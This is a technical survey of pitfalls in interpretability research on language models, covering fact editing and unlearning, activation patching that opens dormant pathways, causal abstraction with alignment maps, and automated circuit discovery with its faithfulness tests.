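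It may also be a mistake to use the success of an edit to test where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates in earlier or later layers. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give the clearest demonstration, although they studied truthfulness rather than individual facts. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up each attention layer) in the model Alpaca-7B, and had made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. They then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these optimized edits, 16 random heads were often as effective as the chosen ones, and about as effective as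 fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. When they edited single heads, five of the 24 they tried at random were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

So the chosen heads seemed to have an advantage because the editing method was weak. A strong enough edit in any of many places can push a model towards the desired behaviour, so success in one place does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour there.

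A failed edit is also weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing found the same early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token as in ordinary language models, and editing worked best in an overlapping but not identical range of layers. Yet edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the editing procedure had prepared the model only for a completely masked answer, while the model fills in an answer bit by bit. Including partly filled answers in the procedure restored much of the performance at the same location.

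### Making a model forget

Where a fact is stored might matter more for removing it from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, than for overriding it. A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it, and a little further training can bring it back.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that Hase's result applies to one kind of localization. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that turn a retrieved fact into an answer over those that retrieve it. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, Guo's team looked for the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose sharply. They treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage and fine-tuned only those MLPs. In two Gemma models and Llama 3, they compared this with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, randomly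 chosen components, and the whole model.

The finer localization helped. Retraining the edited models on half of the original facts brought back up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information in the other half when causal tracing had guided the edits, compared with about 20% when the edits were made to the lookup layers. Models edited at the lookup layers were also much better at giving the new answer to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing.

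The probes alone would be weak evidence that these layers matter, but the retraining test does not depend on the probes. The lookup edits did not have an advantage on every task. For example, most ways of choosing components did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player. On Meng's more varied facts, the lookup edits again carried over better to multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered little after any of the edits, so that test could not distinguish the methods.

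None of these experiments shows where the model stored the facts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using a localization method to supply the right answer would be circular, because other methods would then be scored only on whether they agreed with it. The alternative is to decide where a model may store a fact before the model learns it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing where facts are stored helps to remove them, using questions and answers about invented authors. They taught two models the facts to be forgotten while allowing only a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors (rows of the second weight matrix) to change. They then applied four unlearning methods to either the same 10% or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location had no detectable benefit, with every p-value above 0.3.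 With only five repetitions, the test could have missed a small benefit, but the average scores were close and sometimes better for the wrong region. Lee and colleagues suggest that no single region has to change for a model to forget. But their scores mostly measure what the model outputs after unlearning, so they may not distinguish removing a fact from suppressing it.

To test this, Boglioni and colleagues taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The team then measured whether unlearning methods changed the weights trained on the targeted facts more than the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A method that was told which weights those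 were scored 0.915, as expected.

Next, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and checked whether the forgotten ones resurfaced. The method that changed the right weights leaked least for email addresses, but an existing method that had changed mostly the wrong weights was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the methods had different training objectives. Lee's experiment avoids this by using the same objective in both regions. Combining its design with the resurfacing test would show more clearly whether removing a fact requires changing the weights where it was learned.

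In Boglioni's models, the weights allowed to store each group of data are scattered at random across every layer except the last two. So the question "Which layer stores this email address?" may have no answer, even though the researchers know exactly which weights could store it. Ordinary training doesn't restrict where data can be stored, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may not store its memories very locally.

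## Interventions that produce the effect they are meant to detect

A probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers use interventions such as activation patching. If patching one part of the network changes the output as expected, they usually conclude that the model keeps the relevant information there and relies on it. That conclusion assumes that the patched model reaches its answer by the same route as the unpatched one. But a patch can open a route that the model doesn't normally take, especially when the researcher has trained the patch to change the output.

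### Patching a single direction

A layer carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activation space and leave everything perpendicular to that direction alone. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations for two inputs, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The patch can change the output only if the two inputs differ along $v$ and movement along $v$ can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that $v$ can get one of these properties from each of two unrelated directions.

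Suppose that direction $d$ varies with the input but never affects the output, because the next layer's weights cancel it. Direction $c$ can affect the output, but its value is the same for every normal input. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and inputs A and B differ by 4 along $d$. Patching along $d$ alone has no effect on the output, and patching along $c$ alone has none either, because there is no difference to copy. Now let $v = (d + c)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so

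$$h_B' = h_B + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{d + c}{\sqrt{2}} = h_B + 2d + 2c$$

The patch moves the activation by 2 along $c$, a direction in which normal inputs never move it, and this can change the output. Makelov et al. describe this as activating a dormant pathway.

A tiny network illustrates the effect. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which always equals $x$. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first number corresponds to $d$ and the second to $c$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two numbers, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number also gives 5, so the output alone can't show which direction the network normally uses.

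### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name was introduced first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but it had seemed to contribute little.

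The team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying the position signal, both in the layer 8 MLP and in the hidden state after layer 8 (the residual stream). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patching changes the output as intended. The team then removed the part of each direction that could not matter: for the MLP, the part that its output weights cancel, and for the hidden state, the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.

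| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the cancelled part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

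The middle column uses the difference between the model's scores for the two names. A fall of 100% means the model scores both names equally on average, and a larger fall means it scores the wrong one higher. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared when the part that can't influence the output was removed. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks.

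Makelov's team found similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the cancelled part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing.

Makelov et al. offer an explanation for why ROME can edit facts in layers that causal tracing does not pick out. They closely approximated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction in the MLP, but the intervention failed when they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights cancel. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

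### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. Their main argument is geometric. Activations from real inputs will usually vary partly in directions the next layer ignores, so a direction the model really uses may overlap with them. If it does, losing much of the effect when the overlapping part is removed would not show that the direction is spurious.

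Wu's team use the example of the third hidden number in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct direction. Wu's team calculate that removing its cancelled part leaves only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and their calculation uses a shorter one. They say that rescaling it would make the loss of effect larger, but the rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives the full 5. The combination of the first two numbers also keeps its full effect when its cancelled part is removed and the result is rescaled, so in this network the test doesn't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer's axes would exchange the directions' roles.

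Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. They count the MLP patch as a failure to find anything because it changed only 4.2% of predictions. They point out that a fall of about 50% in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in preference from there leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov's team had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the signal, so one part can matter without changing the answer on its own.

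The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the patch only had to produce the answer from the other prompt. Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to do this without generalizing to other facts. This problem doesn't affect the indirect object experiment, which tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

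Wu's team repeated the indirect object experiment. The direction in the hidden state changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, and the direction in the MLP did so about 4% of the time. The two groups therefore largely agree on the measurements, but they disagree about what the MLP direction is. It may be a by-product of patching, or the MLP may contain two real pathways whose effects normally cancel. Patching one direction would then separate them. In both cases, patching the whole layer would have little effect.

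Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Training can't have built a position mechanism into random weights. The trained MLP might still contain one, but finding such a direction in it isn't evidence that it does.

### How often patches open hidden pathways

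Interventions often produce activations that no normal input would, and dormant pathways are one consequence of this more general problem. Grant, Han and colleagues found it with three common methods, including DAS, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They stress that such activations can be harmless, for example when later layers ignore the difference, and that whether they are harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

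Grant's team also built a small network in which the harm is easy to see. They added the average difference between two classes of input to members of one class, a standard way to push a model from one answer to the other. The answer changed for both example inputs, but for one of them the change came entirely from a unit that was inactive on every normal input of either class.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which patches work by the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On one task, continuing a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted route for three of the four kinds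 of pathway. DAS searches by gradient descent, which takes an artificial shortcut when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

The fourth kind of pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, and only the combination of values was unusual. DAS used these pathways much less. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the models' own signal was strong, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways in GPT-2 but used them more in the larger models.

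Planted pathways don't show how often natural ones occur. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods seemed to depend on neurons outside their normal range. But when a version of DAS had to avoid the most prominent directions, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious.

These low rates are limited evidence for two reasons. Liu and Chen's check caught 80–94% of the patches that succeeded by the wrong route when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. Liu and Chen also patched the hidden state, where Makelov's team recommend patching because they expect fewer illusions there. So the results are reassuring about patches to the hidden state, but they don't settle the argument about MLPs.

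### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching one direction tests whether a network contains a particular variable. *Causal abstraction* tests for a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and tests whether changing those variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of the network. If the effects always match, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network computes.

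A standard test task gives the network two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For the items A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Now replace the result for the first pair with the one from another input, D, E, F, F, where the first pair doesn't match. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the algorithm answers "yes". If the network uses this algorithm, making the same replacement in the corresponding part of its activations should also change its answer to "yes".

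The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so the researcher trains an *alignment map*, $\phi$. This is an invertible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers, in which each variable is supposed to have its own places. The intervention rewrites the activations for both inputs, swaps the numbers in those places, and then applies the inverse map:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}[\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}})]\big)$$

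The network then continues from $h'$. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer is the one the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_{\text{network}}^{(n)} = y_{\text{algorithm}}^{(n)}\big]$$

DAS trains $\phi$ to make the two answers agree. It normally restricts $\phi$ to rotations, and patching along a single direction is the simplest case.

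### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They proved that an alignment map giving perfect agreement then exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
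3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

By the second condition, an activation identifies the input, so it determines everything the algorithm could compute from that input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the value of each variable from the activation and put it wherever it is needed. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of values to an activation that produces the predicted answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce an output from the activation it receives.

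The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter's team tested this by using reversible neural networks as the maps. On the task with four items, their most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in small networks with random weights. In trained networks, a rotation matched the algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third. This difference disappeared with a nonlinear map, so it may not show where the network computes each variable.

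They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was near 100% for models of every size before any training. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, and the two smallest models never learned it. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the experiments cover a case that the proof does not.

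A researcher who asked which part of an untrained model tracks the order of the names would therefore find almost perfect support for an answer. The swaps in the test set were new, so the map hadn't just memorized its training examples. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy fell to a low level. They suggest giving generalization more weight when judging alignment maps.

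This requirement would help but isn't sufficient. Makelov's MLP direction kept its effect on new names and sentence templates, and a similar direction existed when the MLP's weights were random.

### Linearity as an assumption

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, accuracy with a rotation, which is a linear map, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model. This seems to favour linear maps, an intuition that Sutter's team share but say they can't justify formally. Even a rotation may learn part of the task, since it sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

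Restricting the map to rotations assumes that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions. If the network stores a variable in another form, the method will miss it and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the variable is absent. Success with linear maps can't establish the assumption in general, because it provides no evidence about variables stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the result depends on an assumption about how networks represent things if the map is restricted and is guaranteed in advance if it isn't.

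The dilemma is more serious in practice if nonlinear representations are common. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a plainly nonlinear way, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. This gives some support to linear maps as a working assumption, but less than it seems to, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. The same paper links whether a network implements an algorithm to which operations on the network count as evidence. A researcher has to decide which operations count before using a high score as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

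Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parasite Features* that an invertible linear map can join any direction that separates two classes of input to any direction that can change the output, provided the inputs vary little within each class compared with the gap between classes. The map can stretch that gap enough to change the output, while differences within a class remain too small to do so. Makelov's effect is a special case. In the general result, the direction that separates the classes may carry information that the model uses for something else. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

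To test this, the team looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they swapped in activations from a sentence about a woman, which made Pythia-1b favour "are" over "is" after a singular subject. The result shows how easily the method produces evidence for a mechanism that isn't there.

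Their other example is more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time, and a published benchmark had suggested that it might track whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to reveal this variable. The slightly more flexible map seemed to reveal it: swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The team could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

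The ablation is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on those two dimensions, though other parts may have compensated. It doesn't show that the model lacks a carry variable, since the model might store one nonlinearly. The check is useful because it tests something the map wasn't trained for.

### Proposed restrictions

Other proposals restrict the intervention during training. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps patched activations close to normal ones with the intended values. In a test on a language model with 7 billion weights, this made the patched activations more normal without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. They warn that closeness doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, and Liu and Chen's results support this. On the "he" or "she" task, the patches that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to normal activations than those that worked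 properly.

Liu and Chen put their penalty on activity in later layers instead. In GPT-2, it reduced the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on the most visible kinds of planted pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate on the "he" or "she" task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they blocked DAS from using the model's real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes on those pathways still came through the planted route. The penalty can steer a search towards a real mechanism, but it can't make the search fail when no real mechanism is available to it.

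A researcher can also restrict the alignment map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. The same limit on alignment maps would block the stretching in the 2026 theorem about linear maps. It would still allow rotations, which preserve length and are enough for the patch along $(d + c)/\sqrt{2}$. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction requires each variable to have a separate block of the network. This makes the claim more specific, but the researcher still has to choose which maps may define the blocks.

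## One circuit returned for two different tasks

DAS and similar methods test an algorithm that the researcher has already written down. Automated circuit discovery needs only a set of prompts for a task, and it returns a circuit, the part of the network that seems to carry out the task. It returns one circuit per dataset, even if the network handles half of the prompts in one way and half in another.

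### How the software finds a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects a node to a later one that reads its output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about a million. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Build a dataset of prompts for the task, and pair each prompt with a corrupted version that removes the clue to the answer. If a prompt puts a medicine in box D and a rose in box C and then asks what box D holds, the corrupted version asks about a box that isn't on the list.
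2. Score every edge on every prompt. The score is the change in the model's performance when the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
4. Keep the edges with the largest average effects, up to a limit such as 5% of the total.
5. Measure the circuit's faithfulness on new prompts, with all the other edges carrying corrupted values.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, write the average score of an edge $e$ as

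$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big(L\big(M(q \mid \text{do}(e \leftarrow e'))\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $L(M(q))$ is the model's performance on prompt $q$, and $\text{do}(e \leftarrow e')$ replaces the edge's value with the corrupted one. Performance is usually the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Computing $a_e$ directly takes a separate run of the model for every edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients along a path from the corrupted prompt to the original, as integrated gradients does for images.

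The standard faithfulness score for a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is average performance, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. If the full model's performance is 4, the corrupted model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

The faithfulness score can go above 1 or below 0. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, a multiple-choice question, performance was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. This gives a faithfulness score of about 2.2, even though the circuit favoured the right answer and the full model did not. The circuit and the full model differed by only 0.14, but the score divides by the gap between the full model and the corrupted prompt, which was just 0.12.

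Averaging the scores is appropriate if the model processes every prompt in the same way. Suppose instead that half of the prompts depend on edge A and the other half on edge B. Each edge has an effect of 1 on its own half and no effect on the other, so both average 0.5. A circuit made of these two edges would be faithful to the whole dataset, but the result would not show that each prompt uses only one of them. An edge with an effect of 1 on only 2% of the prompts averages 0.02, and the software will probably discard it.

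### Arithmetic and entity binding in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this problem by mixing addition prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity-binding prompts, in which the model has to remember what each box contains. They used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from 600 prompts and with 5% of the model's edges. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts for both tasks.

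| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who looked only at the mixed circuit's faithfulness would have no reason to suspect that it covered two tasks.

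Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matched that circuit's faithfulness. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges must have been unnecessary, or replaceable by edges from the other task's circuit, so a 5% limit evidently allows more than one mechanism.

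With EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. When the team measured each edge's effect directly for this pair, the mixed circuit scored 0.84 on indirect object identification and 0.46 on sequence completion, so the result is not just an artefact of estimating effects from gradients.

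With plain EAP, two of the nine pairs did not show merging. The circuit from mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for arithmetic alone. Rai and colleagues claim only that discovery can merge mechanisms without the faithfulness score showing it.

Their evidence that the two tasks use different mechanisms is that neither circuit is sufficient for the other task. Ablation can instead suggest that tasks share a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models, using circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. These circuits shared many MLPs, which may be necessary for all the tasks without being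 sufficient for any.

Changing the discovery method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and another method found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole components, but they varied more from prompt to prompt. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 89% for whole components. A researcher looking for the circuit behind a task may therefore have to choose between one that is stable across prompts and one that is specific to the task.

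### Variants of the same task

Few people would mix arithmetic and entity binding by accident, but a dataset for a single task could contain a similar mixture unnoticed. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one feature at a time, such as adding a third person to a sentence or replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the random choice of test prompts would explain.

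Of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

If a circuit found on one task works on another, but the reverse fails, that is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because one mechanism may include the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on them. But the last-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, higher than the first-box circuit's 0.80.

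The seven pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Four came from indirect object identification, and three of those, one in each of the three models, paired a circuit for sentences with names with a circuit for sentences with letters. The other three pairs involved box positions. No pair from arithmetic or sequence completion failed in both directions.

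Even these seven vary in strength. One of the box pairs barely qualified, with a shortfall of 5.9 points in one direction against a threshold of 5.3. The threshold also doesn't account for variation in which circuit the software finds. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on sentences with one order of names scored 0.85 on a dataset containing both orders, while that dataset's own circuit scored 0.73. That 12-point gap is about as large as one of the two shortfalls in GPT-2's pair of names and letters, which was 12.7 points.

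Differences between the circuits' edges are even weaker evidence. Pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, but two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 circuits for a copying task in five models, some found using prompts with common words and others using prompts with rare words. The circuits had different edges but generally worked on each other's prompts, so they seemed to carry out the same computation.

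To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. Failure to transfer can therefore be informative, even though different edges alone are not.

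Two mechanisms may also share components, and comparing edges would miss this. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that prompts for indirect object identification fall into clusters, and that attention heads receive systematically different signals in each cluster. When the same task appeared in several languages, models reused components but often passed different signals between them.

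### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the dataset before averaging. Their method scores every edge on each prompt and keeps the edges that account for 99% of the total effect. It then groups prompts with similar edges and runs ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in both directions, all of the indirect object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits were clearly faithful to different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven.

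For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently easier to tell apart than circuits from random groups. When all the prompts came from one task, the team also had to fix the number of groups in advance, because the automatic rule typically chose ten groups for data with only two or three variants.

The grouping step also assumes that the prompts form at least two groups, because the automatic search started at two. A researcher can still discover afterwards that all the prompts belong together by testing each group's circuit on the other groups. In one example where both variants' circuits transferred, every group's circuit worked on every variant. The method also assumes that edge scores reflect the model's mechanism, which is uncertain when two discovery methods can find such different circuits for the same task.

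### Testing the circuit hypothesis

Discovery software always returns a circuit, so researchers need tests that the circuit can fail. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The test allowed either to win on up to 60% of the prompts.
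- **Independence:** After the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** Every edge should matter. The test compares the effect of removing an edge with the effect of removing one from a random path added to the circuit. After a Bonferroni correction, it flags edges that matter no more than the random ones.

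The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from programs compiled into transformers, so the correct circuit was known. Among the others, the induction circuit continues repeated text, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes a year so that an event ends after it begins.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
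|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than and indirect object circuits came from GPT-2 Small, and the other discovered circuits came from even smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect object circuit's edges without much effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. They contained information about how GPT-2 did the tasks, though they were neither complete nor minimal.

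A pass means only that the test found no violation, and too little data could be the reason. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. The compiled programs show that a correct circuit can pass, and the failures of the other circuits show that the tests could detect at least some faults.

The result of a test also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation can greatly affect faithfulness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.956 for the best-known indirect object identification circuit when activations outside the circuit are replaced with averages, and 0.644 when they are replaced with values from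 other prompts.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit may score well because it answers correctly, even if the model sometimes doesn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on prompts that GPT-2 Small answered correctly and prompts it answered incorrectly. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so what a circuit did on those few would barely affect an average over all prompts.

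They tested the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand and three that software had found, replacing the ablated activations with averages. The circuits matched the model on 97.3–99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Only two names were possible answers, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer. The handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

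One possible explanation is that the model's errors tend to be close calls, which a small change in its scores could reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, but every indirect object circuit still had a gap. For one method, giving errors half the total weight during discovery raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

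The handmade circuit missed some of the model's errors partly because it left out computations that contributed to them. When the team restored the outputs of selected attention heads at 63 head-and-position combinations, agreement on errors in new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name, with the same loss of agreement on correct answers, raised it to 20.4%.

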